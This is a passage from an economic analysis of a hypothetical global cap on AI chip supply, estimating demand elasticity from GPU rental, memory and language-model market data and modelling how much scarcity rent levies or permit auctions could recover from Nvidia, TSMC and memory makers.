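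Prices fell from 2023 to 2025 as a shortage ended, so this period can be used to estimate the elasticity from a rise in supply instead of a cut. Epoch AI's estimate that computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year implies that supply increased almost 14-fold between the second half of 2023 and December 2025. The composite index fell by 58 percent. If demand had not changed, the elasticity would be 2.63 ÷ 0.857, or 3.1. But demand grew enormously, which accounts for many of the additional rentals. If demand at constant prices doubled every year, it grew 4.6-fold over the period. Lower prices then account for only the remaining threefold increase, and the elasticity is 1.10 ÷ 0.857, or 1.3.

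| Assumed growth in demand at constant prices | Elasticity, composite index | Elasticity, one-year contracts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 4.8 |
| 2-fold a year | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 2.5-fold a year | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| 3-fold a year | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The price data cannot show which row is right, and the estimated price increase depends heavily on the choice. With the composite index, halving supply would raise the price about 1.7-fold if demand had been doubling every year, and about 17-fold if it had been tripling.

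GPU rental prices turned upward in late 2025. One-year H100 contracts rose by almost 40 percent between October and March, even though Nvidia had released faster and more efficient chips since the H100. By March, customers could no longer find GPUs to rent without a long commitment, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). The firm attributed the surge largely to AI agents and to image and video generation. It called demand "relatively inelastic (for now)" and argued that if AI tools return five to ten times what they cost, rents could rise a long way before customers cut back.

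The increases continued into the autumn. The H100 reached $3.28 an hour on the trading platform Ornn in early September, 22 percent more than a month earlier (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*). In the three months to early December, the price of the newer B200 rose from $6.38 to $8.92 according to Ornn, and from $5.52 to $6.62 according to SemiAnalysis (Сизов, 2026, *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article).

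Kress's remarks on Nvidia's August earnings call implied that the company could supply about 85 percent of what its customers wanted (q = 1.7 ÷ 2). Combined with SemiAnalysis' price increase for the B200, that gives an elasticity of 0.163 ÷ 0.182, or 0.9. Ornn's larger increase gives 0.163 ÷ 0.335, or 0.5. These estimates are rough because Kress was describing purchases of new chips over the coming year, while the indices measure current rents.

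Reports from the same autumn also differed on whether the shortage was ending. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply" in November. The index providers in the TechCrunch article saw only a brief dip. The reports may differ partly because their sources count different things. In mid-October an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

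### Markets under export limits

US export rules have created a shortage in China by keeping Nvidia's best chips from buyers there. The premium these buyers pay for smuggled accelerators is the nearest existing equivalent to a price under a government limit, but it is a poor basis for estimating an elasticity. Smugglers sell in private deals that outsiders can seldom verify, and their prices include compensation for the risk of getting caught. A premium on a small number of chips also reflects only what the most determined buyers will pay.

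Chinese companies have had alternatives too, including renting Nvidia chips in other countries. New US restrictions reduced these rentals in the autumn of 2026, which freed capacity for other customers. The chief executive of one GPU rental company told TechCrunch that perhaps one gigawatt might return to the market, too little to cause a glut. Ornn's head of markets saw a single small dip in on-demand prices. Export rules can lower prices outside the restricted market because they shift chips from one group of buyers to another, whereas a global cap would leave fewer chips for buyers everywhere.

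### Why sellers charge less than buyers would pay

All these calculations assume that the price rose until demand matched supply, but there is good evidence that it didn't in either market. Companies that rent out GPUs on demand usually keep their prices fixed for long periods, so when demand surges, they run out of free machines before they raise prices. The composite H100 index stayed near $2.80 an hour through the winter even as on-demand capacity ran out. Where prices did move freely, they went far higher. In the spring of 2026, SemiAnalysis found customers competing to pay $14 an hour for B200s in Amazon's spot market, while SemiAnalysis's own B200 index was at $3.68. The spot market is small, and $14 would not have been the clearing price for every B200, but the clearing price was probably above $3.68.

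Long contracts have a similar effect on memory prices. Several US cloud companies signed multi-year agreements that restrict price increases, according to TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026). By the fourth quarter of 2026, price ceilings applied to nearly half of all DRAM purchases, Yicai reported. If prices for that half did not rise at all, an average increase of 12.5 percent would mean an increase of about 25 percent on the rest.

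Memory makers now ration by quantity as well. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reports that industry sources expected DRAM supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30 to 50 percent for two to three quarters. TrendForce's forecasts add up to a price increase of only about 28 percent over three quarters (EconoTimes, *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter*, 2026). With these numbers, the formula gives an elasticity between 1.5 and 2.8, several times the estimate for earlier in the year. Buyers are unlikely to have become that much more flexible in a few months. More likely, contracts are holding prices down while some customers go without. Total shipments are still growing, so the cuts Han describes probably fall on particular groups of customers.

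Sellers have reasons not to collect this money. SK Hynix has signed agreements with 14 customers, usually for five years, that cover more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity. The agreements keep prices within a set range, and in return SK Hynix gets deposits and predictable sales. GPU rental companies use long contracts to borrow on better terms.

When sellers charge less than buyers would pay, the difference is scarcity rent. It exists before any cap and goes to the companies that secured chips cheaply. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates that customers with contracts of five years or longer pay between a quarter and just under half of the short-term price. Short-term customers pay about $40 million a year per megawatt of computing capacity, while Microsoft pays the data-center company IREN $9.7 million under a five-year contract. For one gigawatt, the gap would be about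 $30 billion a year. Not all of the gap is rent, because a five-year customer takes on risk that a three-month customer avoids, and the short-term price would fall if every contract were that short. But some customers are already turning cheap contracts into cash, and SemiAnalysis heard of renters dividing up their clusters and subletting them.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a cloud company can buy an accelerator for $30,000 when the clearing price is $45,000. If it needed a government permit to buy the chip, it would bid up to $15,000 for one. The treasury would then collect money that does not appear in any chip company's profits. The cloud company would bear the cost, so buyers as well as chip makers would have reason to oppose an auction. Auctioning permits for new chips would not capture the rent on machines that customers already hold under old contracts.

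Nobody can say how large this hidden rent is, because most computing power is sold through private negotiation. *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (Salmon, 2025) described a system in which an AI company phones a cloud provider to ask for a price. The auction designer Paul Milgrom's company was then working on an exchange that would replace these calls with open bidding. A permit auction would also produce a public price for new chips.

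### How a lasting cap would differ

Rationing makes the estimates above too high, because the clearing price rose by more than the recorded price. Hoarding also makes them too high when it inflates the shortfall that sellers report. SemiAnalysis found that customers with on-demand GPUs refused to give them up, and 蘇 reported that PC makers were still buying eagerly because they expected memory to stay scarce in 2027. According to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, brokers were saying by December that some AI startups had overcommitted and were quietly trying to offload servers. If customers asked for twice the supply but needed only 1.5 times as much, the HBM elasticity would be 0.51 rather than 0.87.

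Hoarding can also bias the result upward. Stockpiling pushes prices up for a while, and when it stops, prices may fall even without new supply. A government that based its revenue forecast on the peak would collect less than it expected. A permanent cap could also set off stockpiling in its first months, particularly if governments announced it long before it took effect.

Buyers who expect a shortage to end have less reason to change how they work. Under a lasting cap they would have years to adapt, and there are already signs that some are doing so. Some large customers have reportedly switched from 12-layer to 8-layer HBM stacks, which SK Hynix explained as a way to build more accelerators from a limited supply of memory. When server makers raised prices early in 2026, some rental companies delayed or abandoned new data centers. Businesses are also learning to use cheaper models. An economist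 at the payments company Ramp told Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, that the heaviest corporate users of AI were slowing their spending the most. These changes would make demand more elastic over time and reduce the revenue from a cap.

A five-year contract can cost much less per year than a three-month one, partly because both sides expect computing power to become cheaper. A cap with no end date would weaken that expectation and move long-term prices closer to short-term ones. Even in the spring of 2026, not every part of the market had this gap. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that some companies were paying more than the current rate to secure GPUs for later.

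Memory is also an imperfect stand-in for accelerators. The HBM price increase expected for 2027 adds only about 5 percent to an accelerator's price, so few customers will cancel an order over it. Accelerators, by contrast, make up most of the cost of an AI data center. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in October that a gigawatt of AI infrastructure costs about $50 billion to build, including about $40 billion for Nvidia's equipment. If the price of that equipment doubled, the project would cost 80 percent more. Demand for accelerators is therefore probably more elastic than demand for HBM, even though the buyers are the same companies.

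For a modest cut in the supply of accelerators, an elasticity between 0.5 and 1.3 seems defensible. The lower end comes from ordinary DRAM and from Ornn's B200 prices, and the upper end comes from the fall in H100 rents, assuming demand was doubling every year. If the formula still held for a cut as large as half, the price would rise to between 1.7 and 4 times its original level. Total spending on new chips would fall by about 15 percent at the lower price and double at the higher one.

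## Studies of demand and the finances of chip buyers

Estimates based on past shortages depend on a guess about how much buyers would have bought at the old price. Statistical studies can avoid that guess by comparing purchases made at different prices. The studies closest to AI chips cover language models and cloud computing, so their results have to be converted before they apply to the chips themselves.

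### Demand for language models

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. Several companies often sell the same open-source model there at different prices. The paper compares those prices with the number of tokens (the fragments of text by which suppliers measure use) each company sold per day, in 32,539 observations. Ignoring differences between models gives a price elasticity of demand of 0.55, which is too low because better models both cost more and attract more use. Comparing suppliers of the same model gives 1.08. The preferred estimate, 1.11, also controls for lasting differences between suppliers and daily changes in each model's popularity. Its standard error implies a range of roughly 0.7 to 1.5.

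Total demand almost certainly responds less to price than this. A customer whose supplier raises its price can buy the same model elsewhere, but a global cap would raise costs for every supplier at once. Demirer and colleagues expect the market-wide elasticity to be substantially smaller for this reason. OpenRouter's software also automatically sends many requests to cheaper suppliers, so part of the measured response does not reflect customers' decisions.

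In *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, Lisk (2026) studied 27 weeks of data from the same marketplace. Individual models' prices hardly moved, so Lisk grouped each developer's models into flagship, balanced and value products and estimated how customers choose among them. The average elasticity for a single product is 0.78, or 1.10 if the market is assumed to be smaller. In the model, customers can also buy none of the products, and Lisk assumes that this option accounts for half the market. If every price rises by 1 percent, total use in the model falls by about 0.1 percent (the price coefficient of 0.211 times 0.5). This result depends on the assumed market size, so it does not measure total demand, but the gap between 0.78 and 0.1 suggests how much switching between products can inflate an elasticity estimate.

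*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses weekly sales of 261 model versions to estimate a price elasticity of demand of about 0.7. An estimate based on developers' changes to their own list prices is somewhat higher, at 0.87, with a range of 0.36 to 1.49. Again, customers who leave one model mostly move to another, and OpenRouter's customers are unusually willing to switch.

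*State of AI* (2026), an analysis of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, describes overall demand as inelastic, meaning ε is below 1. Businesses pay high prices for important tasks, while hobbyists look for cheap models. Other researchers assume a value. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026) uses 0.2 to 0.7. Pass (2026), in *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work*, expects demand for AI use to have an elasticity above 1 because lower prices make new applications worthwhile.

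### Demand for cloud computing and servers

Demand for cloud computing is closer to demand for chips, because customers rent the machines themselves. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (Hull and Sattath, 2026) collects three estimates. The oldest is 1.2, for Amazon's cloud in 2013. Jin, Peng and Wang (2026) found averages between 0.63 and 0.94 for different groups of virtual machines, and Brand and colleagues (2025) found about 0.5 in a market with both spot and on-demand prices. These customers mostly rented general-purpose computers, and many could have run their own servers instead.

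The Amazon figure comes from *Price Elasticity in the Enterprise Computing Resource Market* (Jiang, Lee and Zomaya, 2016), which also found demand "extremely inelastic" for both server sales and server rental. Those servers were a small part of most customers' costs, whereas accelerators are the largest cost of an AI data center, so the finding probably understates how much AI companies would respond to a change in price.

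### From AI services to chips

Cloud companies buy accelerators to sell AI services, so their demand for chips is a derived demand. Suppose chips account for a share k of the price of a service, and the provider passes on higher costs dollar for dollar. A 1 percent increase in chip prices then raises the service price by k percent and reduces sales by kη percent, where η is the elasticity of demand for the service. Chip purchases fall by the same percentage if each unit of service needs a fixed number of chips. With k = 0.4 and η = 0.8, the elasticity of demand for chips would be 0.32.

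Providers can also economize on chips, for example by paying engineers to write more efficient software. Let σ be the percentage by which the ratio of other inputs to chips rises when chips become 1 percent more expensive relative to those inputs. In a competitive market, where the service price equals its cost, the standard formula is

ε = kη + (1 − k)σ

With σ = 0.3, the elasticity in the example rises from 0.32 to 0.50.

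The same reasoning applies to HBM, which makes up about 9 percent of an accelerator's price at projected 2027 prices. If demand for accelerators had an elasticity of 1 and designers could not reduce the memory in each one, demand for HBM would have an elasticity of 0.09.

### A data center when the chip price doubles

A 100-megawatt data center with Nvidia's Blackwell chips can be used to find k for computing power. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) calculate in *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that such a site earns nearly $200 million a month at mid-2026 rents, or about $2.4 billion a year. Its equipment costs $2.5 billion at the $25 billion per gigawatt that Nvidia gave for Blackwell. Huang's figures for a gigawatt suggest that the site's buildings and power systems cost another $1 billion.

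The table spreads the cost of the equipment over five years and the cost of the buildings over fifteen, with a 10 percent annual return on both. The figure for running costs is an assumption.

| Per year | Chip price today | Chip price doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia equipment | $660 million | $1,320 million |
| Buildings and power systems | $130 million | $130 million |
| Electricity, staff and maintenance | $200 million | $200 million |
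| Total cost | $990 million | $1,650 million |
| Revenue at mid-2026 rents | $2,400 million | $2,400 million |
| Left over | $1,410 million | $750 million |

The site would remain profitable if the price doubled and would break even at about 3.1 times today's price, assuming rents hold steady for five years. If the owner expected rents to fall by 30 percent a year, in line with the usual decline in the price of chip performance, it could pay at most about 1.6 times today's price. A cap would slow or reverse that decline, so the limit depends heavily on how long buyers expect the cap to last.

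Some owners could absorb much less of an increase in chip prices. Microsoft pays IREN $9.7 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, a site of this size would bring in $970 million a year, slightly less than it costs at today's chip price. An owner with such a contract could not afford more expensive chips unless its customer agreed to pay more.

Chips make up 67 percent of the site's cost, but only 27 percent of its revenue at mid-2026 rents. If competition kept rents close to cost, k would be 0.67, and the cloud elasticities of 0.5 to 1.2, with σ = 0.3, would give a chip elasticity of about 0.4 to 0.9. At mid-2026 rents the response would be smaller, because an extra $660 million would raise a $2.4 billion bill by only 27 percent. The owner might absorb the increase and buy as many chips as before.

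Cloud companies pass on at least some of their costs. Caixin Global (2026) reported in March that Chinese providers including Alibaba and Tencent were raising prices for AI computing and storage by 5 to 34 percent because of strong demand and more expensive hardware.

### What AI developers and cloud companies could pay

Suppose the doubled chip price raises the cost of renting computing power by 67 percent. Zhang and colleagues use a median gross margin of 73 percent for AI developers, which leaves 27 percent of revenue for the cost of serving customers. Even if all of that cost were rent, it would rise to 45 percent of revenue, and a developer that kept its prices the same would still have a gross margin of 55 percent.

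Companies that host open-source models have thinner margins. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) compared 2024 prices for two of Meta's Llama 3 models with the cost of renting the GPUs, and found markups of less than a factor of two. Rent therefore made up more than half the price, and a 67 percent increase in rent would raise the price by at least a third. A cap would probably affect cheap, high-volume uses first, and the customers for those uses are also the most sensitive to price.

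Training is harder to finance because a developer pays for it before the new model earns anything. Zhang and colleagues estimate that in 2025, what OpenAI and Anthropic each earned after paying to run their models was less than the value those models lost as competitors released better ones. The estimate for OpenAI depends on counting the cost of serving free users. Both companies needed investors' money to keep expanding, so their willingness to pay for training chips depended partly on investors' expectations. But their revenue was growing about three- to fourfold a year, so the 2025 accounts are a poor guide to what they could afford now.

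Cloud companies are limited mainly by how much they are willing to invest. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put spending on computing clusters by the largest US technology companies at about $670 billion in 2026, around 2 percent of US GDP. Doubling the price of Nvidia's equipment would make a project 80 percent more expensive, so a company with a fixed budget would build 44 percent less, which corresponds to an elasticity of 0.85.

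With an elasticity of 0.5, the companies would buy 29 percent fewer chips but spend 27 percent more in total, or about $180 billion a year across the group. That seems possible, since TrendForce expected the major cloud companies to almost double their capital spending in 2026. But they planned that increase to get far more computing power, and shareholders may be less patient with higher spending that buys less. With an elasticity of 1.3, total spending would fall by 27 percent.

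### What Nvidia's margin implies

Profit margins offer another way to estimate elasticity. A seller that can set any price p, and pays c to make one more chip, chooses the price that maximizes (p − c) × q(p), where q(p) is the quantity it sells. At that price, a small increase would gain exactly as much on the remaining sales as it lost on the others. This gives

(p − c) ÷ p = 1/ε

The left side is the margin over marginal cost. If it equaled Nvidia's gross margin of about 75 percent, ε would be 1 ÷ 0.75, or 1.33.

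Gross margin is based on average production cost, but the next chip may cost Nvidia more than the average to make, especially if Nvidia has to outbid competitors for scarce memory. If the true margin on that chip were 60 percent, the elasticity would be 1.67. If some of the reported production costs are fixed, the true margin is higher than 75 percent and the elasticity is lower than 1.33.

Rationing is a more serious problem. If customers want more chips than Nvidia can supply, it could raise its price without losing a sale. In that case, it has chosen its price for some other reason, such as keeping customers loyal, and its margin is very weak evidence about elasticity. Nvidia's customers can also switch to chips from AMD or Google, which would not help them much under a cap on all accelerators. Total demand should therefore be less elastic than demand for Nvidia's chips alone.

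The language-model market provides a partial test of the method. From the 73 percent gross margin, Zhang and colleagues calculate a price response of 1.39 for a single model version, and 1.87 for a developer that considers how its models compete with each other. The response to actual price changes was 0.87. The margin method therefore appears to overestimate the response, although the uncertainty around 0.87 is wide enough to include 1.39. If the method overestimated by the same proportion for Nvidia, the company's figure of 1.33 would fall to about 0.8.

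### Why the response grows with time

Zhang and colleagues find that OpenRouter customers take five and a half weeks to make half of their eventual adjustment, even though they can switch models by changing one line of software. A cloud company with a half-built data center needs far longer to adjust. Demirer and colleagues likewise warn that short-run price changes may have little effect even if lower prices greatly increase use over several years.

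That long-run effect is hard to measure. OpenRouter's weekly traffic rose from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, while the price of a given level of AI capability fell by about 70 percent a year. Dividing the growth in traffic by the fall in price, both in logarithms, gives an elasticity of about 3. But much of the growth came from new customers and better models, and would have happened even at constant prices.

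**Software.** Expensive chips give developers a reason to use smaller models and write more efficient code. More efficient software can lower or raise demand for chips, and with it their price. If chips were the only cost and each could do twice as much work, the price of AI services would halve, use would rise by a factor of 2^η, and the number of chips needed would change by a factor of 2^(η − 1). With η = 0.8, that number would fall by 13 percent. With η = 1.3, it would rise by 23 percent, an outcome known as the Jevons paradox, after the economist who observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

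Older chips make up a growing share of capacity as a cap continues. If owners scrapped nothing, the share of capacity less than a year old would fall from about 70 percent to about 23 percent after three years of frozen output. New output would then be only 6 percent of the baseline, but total capacity would be about 18 percent of its baseline. If the price depends on total capacity and the elasticity is 1, the price would be about 5.6 times the baseline, compared with 16 times if buyers could use only new chips. A calculation based on new output alone would need an elasticity of 1.6 to give the same price.

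**Uncapped hardware** could include gaming GPUs, ordinary processors and chips just below the cap's threshold. Switching to it takes time because developers have to adapt their software and manufacturers have to expand production. A narrow definition of an accelerator would make demand for the capped chips more elastic and reduce the revenue.

Buyers' expectations about how long the cap will last could limit the price even in the first months. In the Carnegie model, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt site $543 million, or about 22 percent of its $2.5 billion chip bill. A buyer confident that the cap would end within a year would rather wait than pay much more than 22 percent extra for chips. A developer afraid of losing customers to a competitor would probably pay more.

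### The range for ε

For the first year of a cap, an elasticity of 0.5 to 1.0 is reasonable, with 0.7 as a central value. The converted cloud estimates, the fixed-budget calculation and the adjusted margin estimate all fall in or near this range. Most of the higher figures include switching between suppliers, which would not help buyers if every supplier faced the same shortage. Past shortages suggested an upper limit of 1.3, but that figure came from H100 rents over more than two years, which gave buyers time to adjust.

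After three years or more, a price elasticity of demand of 0.8 to 1.6 seems reasonable, with 1.2 as a central value. The low end fits buyers who keep their budgets roughly fixed and find few substitutes. The high end allows for the growing stock of older chips. No study measures this long-run response directly, so the range is a judgment.

| If a cap halves the supply of new chips | Elasticity | Price compared with baseline | Total spending on new chips |
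|---|---|---|---|
| First year, low | 0.5 | 4.0× | +100% |
| First year, central | 0.7 | 2.7× | +35% |
| First year, high | 1.0 | 2.0× | no change |
| After three years, low | 0.8 | 2.4× | +19% |
| After three years, central | 1.2 | 1.8× | −11% |
| After three years, high | 1.6 | 1.5× | −23% |

The low elasticities give implausible results for very deep cuts. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 90 percent cut would raise the price a hundredfold and total spending tenfold. Spending on Nvidia's data-center products alone would exceed $4 trillion a year, over four times what Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the whole world to spend on data centers in 2026.

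## Economic theory: how much of the rent a levy or an auction can take

A cap can make buyers spend more on chips without bringing governments any money, because the sellers may keep the increase. The share a levy or a quota auction could recover depends mostly on how hard the sellers compete with each other.

In a hypothetical market, demand follows P = 100 − Q, where P is the price and Q is the number of chips sold. Each chip costs 20 to make, and for now there are no research or factory costs. If governments cap output at 20 chips, the price is 80. Each chip then sells for 60 more than it costs to make, for a total of 1,200, which is the most a levy or auction could collect.

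### Many sellers

If many sellers offer identical chips, competition pushes the price down to what a chip costs to make, which is 20. Buyers would want 80 chips at that price, but the cap allows only 20. Suppose a government auctions 20 permits, and buyers need one for each chip. A buyer who values a chip at 80 and can get it for 20 will bid up to 60 for the permit, so the auction raises 1,200. A levy of 60 per chip raises the same amount, because it lifts the sellers' cost per chip to 80, and buyers want exactly 20 chips at that price.

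This is the textbook case for treating a levy and an auction as equivalent. The earlier example of a $30,000 permit similarly assumes that chip makers keep charging $30,000 for an accelerator after the cap takes effect. That assumption holds if competition is strong, but a seller with market power could charge more.

### One seller

Before the cap, a monopolist in the same market would sell 40 chips at a price of 60, for a profit of 1,600. The cap cuts sales to 20, and the government auctions permits to buyers. If the seller held its price at 60, each permit would be worth 20 and the auction would raise 400, all of the scarcity rent.

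But the seller has no reason to keep its price at 60. It can sell only 20 chips, and it will sell all 20 at any price up to 80. Above 80 it would lose customers and profit, so it charges 80. The permits are then worthless, and bidders who expect this offer nothing for them.

Krishna (1990), in *The Case of the Vanishing Revenues*, proved that auctioning import quota permits never raises any revenue if the good has a single foreign supplier that can charge each country a different price. Krishna concluded that existing estimates of auction revenue were too high because they assumed competition.

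The result is less severe if traders can resell the good across borders, because the supplier then has to charge the same price everywhere. Suppose two countries each have the demand curve above, and only one of them limits imports to 20. The supplier would set a single price of 70, because raising it to 80 would lose too many sales in the other country. Permits would be worth 10 each and raise 200. With a milder limit of 27 or more, the supplier would raise its price to the clearing price, and permits would again be worth nothing. Krishna found that, in general, revenue stays at zero unless the quota is well below free-trade imports. A global cap on AI chips would leave no uncapped country where the seller could lose sales by raising its price, so in this one respect it is a worse setting for a permit auction than a national quota.

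Unlike this monopolist, Nvidia and TSMC currently appear to charge less than buyers would pay, so permits could be worth something in the first years of a cap. But an auction would reveal the gap between the seller's price and the clearing price, so Nvidia would learn how much more it could charge when its contracts came up for renewal.

### Levies on a single seller

A levy on the seller works better than permits for buyers, but a levy per chip cannot take all the rent. At an output of 20, each chip sells for 80, but the last one adds only 60 to the seller's revenue because selling it slightly lowers the price of all the others. The seller makes that chip only if its cost plus the levy is no more than 60. The highest levy that keeps output at the cap is therefore 40, which raises 800. At a levy of 60, the seller would make only 10 chips and the government would collect 600.

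| One seller, cap of 20 | Chips sold | Public revenue | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 20 | 0 | 1,200 |
| Buyers' permits, seller's price stays at 60 | 20 | 400 | 800 |
| Buyers' permits, seller's price rises to 80 | 20 | 0 | 1,200 |
| Levy of 40 per chip | 20 | 800 | 400 |
| Levy of 60 per chip | 10 | 600 | 100 |
| Levy of two-thirds of the price | 20 | 1,067 | 133 |
| Levy of 90% of profit | 20 | 1,080 | 120 |
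| Seller buys all 20 permits as a block for 1,150 | 20 | 1,150 | 50 |

A levy set as a percentage of the price takes more than a levy per chip because it weakens the incentive to cut output. If the seller makes fewer chips to push up the price, the government takes two-thirds of the increase. Blackorby and Murty's *Unit Versus Ad Valorem Taxes* (2007) shows that, for a monopolist, switching from a per-unit tax to the equivalent percentage tax moves money from the seller to the government and leaves their combined total unchanged. In the example, that total is 1,200 in both cases. Delipalla and Keen's *The Comparison Between Ad Valorem and Specific Taxation under Imperfect Competition* finds that percentage taxes also raise more revenue when there are a few sellers, and that consumer prices are lower.

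Percentage levies are easier to avoid, however. Nvidia sells accelerators together with networking equipment, so it could charge less for the accelerator and more for the rest of the rack. A TPU that Google keeps for itself has no price on which to calculate a percentage, but inspectors could count it for a per-chip levy.

A levy on profit could take still more, because the output that maximizes the seller's profit before the levy also maximizes it afterward. But at a rate of 90 percent, a dollar of wasteful spending costs the seller only 10 cents, so it would have little reason to control its costs and a strong reason to report its profits elsewhere.

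If the government sells all the permits to the seller as one block, the seller's output also stays the same, because using fewer permits saves it nothing once it has paid. But the government would have difficulty setting the price. If it asked for 1,250, the seller would do better to refuse and make no chips. An auction would not reveal the right price, since there is only one bidder. A seller that knew the government wanted the chips could also hold out for a lower price.

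### A few sellers

Even a second seller lets a levy raise much more. Suppose n equal-sized companies each decide how many chips to make, and the market then sets the price. The highest levy that keeps output at 20 is 60 − 20/n per chip. This raises 800 in total with one company, 1,000 with two and 1,100 with four.

The revenue from a permit auction depends more on how good the second-best supplier is. *Optimal capacity allocation in a vertical industry* (Antelo and Bru, 2022) models a market with one low-cost supplier and several less efficient ones, in which a government auctions the right to use the product. If the rivals' cost in the example is 35, the best supplier cannot charge more than 35, so a permit is worth 80 − 35 = 45. The auction raises 900, and the best supplier keeps 300. Krishna's case is the extreme in which no rival exists.

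For AI chips, the comparison would have to use the cost of equal performance, including the cost of rewriting software for a different chip. Nvidia's rivals would also need to be able to supply enough chips. They now provide up to 40 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. If their share of new chips is similar, they could supply up to four-fifths of the chips allowed under a cap that halved output, and perhaps more if TSMC gave them production lines that Nvidia no longer needed. A tight cap could therefore increase competition among chip designers. Google would compete even if it never sold a TPU, because it could bid for permits to use its own chips, which it gets at close to cost. Nvidia would then have to lower its prices so that its customers could outbid Google.

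A rough calculation for Nvidia shows how much competition matters for a levy per chip. Let e be the price elasticity of demand for Nvidia's own chips, which is higher than for all AI chips together. The highest levy that gives Nvidia no reason to cut its output is

P × (1 − 1/e) − c

where P is the price under the cap and c is what Nvidia pays to make one more accelerator. Suppose a cap doubles the price from $113,000 to $226,000, and c is $28,500. If e is 2, the highest levy is $84,500, less than the scarcity rent of $113,000. If e is 4, it is $141,000, which would collect all the scarcity rent and part of the existing margin. The two are equal when e is about 2.7.

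The formula gives a negative number at a value of 0.7, the central estimate for the whole market in a cap's first year. A company that controlled the entire market would then gain by selling fewer chips than the cap allowed, even without a levy. Nvidia's rivals are the main restraint on Nvidia doing this, since they could use any part of the cap that it left unused.

Governments could also give some permits to the sellers and auction the rest. *Auction Quotas with a Foreign Duopoly* (Tan, 2000) showed that this may benefit a country importing from two foreign companies. One plausible reason is that a company holding permits gains less by raising its price until the permits are worthless. However, Tan measured the benefit to the whole country, and the permits given away raise no revenue.

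### When one company holds many permits

Concentrated ownership of permits can raise revenue, but it can also push output below the cap. If the cap in the example were 60 and many companies held permits, the clearing price would be 40 and each permit would be worth 20, or 1,200 in total. A single company holding all 60 would use only 40, sell at a price of 60 and earn 1,600, so it could outbid everyone else. Each permit it wins makes the next one more valuable to it, because a permit it leaves unused can't add to supply and lower the price. Krishna's *Auctions with Endogenous Valuations, The Snowball Effect Revisited* analyzes auctions of this kind, in which the value of a permit depends on competition in a later market.

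Antelo and Bru found a way to use some of this power without reducing output. Suppose the cap is 50, the best supplier's cost is 20, its rivals' cost is 35, and the permit holders are cloud companies that resell computing power. Sold in small lots, the permits are worth 15 each and raise 750 in total. If one cloud company holds 30 of them, it can threaten to buy from the rivals and leave some permits unused, which would raise the price of computing power. To prevent this, the best supplier has to offer the cloud company a discount. Expecting the discount, the cloud company bids 506 for its block instead of 450, and total revenue rises to 806. It still uses all its permits, so consumers pay no more than before.

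The gain arises only if the large company may leave permits unused and resale is banned. If resale were allowed, the company would buy up the small lots and restrict output. At a cap of 20 the gain disappears, because nobody would profit from leaving permits unused when chips are that scarce. Under a tight cap on AI chips, limiting how many permits one company may hold would therefore cost little or no revenue.

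### Nvidia, TSMC and the memory makers

In the real supply chain, several companies could take the rent before a government does. Even if designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Google competed hard for permits, TSMC could, like Krishna's monopolist, raise its wafer prices until the permits were worth little. The memory makers would find this harder, because they would have idle HBM capacity and so would be pushed to undercut each other.

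Market power at more than one stage also reduces what a levy per chip can raise. Suppose a sole supplier sells to a sole designer, and each adds its own markup. With a cost of 20 and the same demand curve, they would sell only 20 chips without a cap, at a price of 80. A cap of 20 would therefore have no effect, and any levy would reduce output below 20. With a cap of 10, half of what they would otherwise sell, the highest levy that keeps output at the cap raises 400 of a total rent of 700, or 57 percent. The equivalent figure for a single monopolist was 67 percent.

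This probably overstates the problem for AI chips. Companies avoid part of the double markup when they agree on quantities as well as prices, as SK Hynix has done with its main customers for 2027.

**Charging only one company.** The effect of charging only one company depends on what the charge applies to. Suppose the 60 of rent on each of the 20 chips is divided into 40 for Nvidia, 10 for TSMC and 10 for the memory makers. A levy of 30 per chip leaves 30 for the three to share, whichever of them pays it. If Nvidia paid, it would bear the whole levy while its supply contracts had fixed prices, but it could press its suppliers to accept less at renewal. If the three then shared the remaining rent in the original proportions, Nvidia would get 20, TSMC 5 and the memory makers 5. Buyers would still pay 80 per chip, unless the levy reduced output or sellers had been charging less than the clearing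 price and used the levy to justify an increase.

A levy on Nvidia's profit alone would help its suppliers. At a rate of 80 percent, it would take 32 of the 40 Nvidia earns in profit per chip and raise 640 in total. But Nvidia would resist price increases less, because each extra dollar paid to a supplier would reduce its profit after the levy by only 20 cents. If TSMC and the memory makers raised their prices by a combined 20 per chip, public revenue would fall to 320, while Nvidia's profit after the levy would fall by only 4 per chip. To prevent this, the United States, Taiwan and South Korea would have to levy profits at similar rates.

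Faivre and Cen warn that it is difficult to choose where in the AI supply chain to apply a tax, partly because it is hard to define which activities count as AI. This is less of a problem for finished accelerators than for electricity or cloud services, which have many uses besides AI.

### Auctions with few bidders

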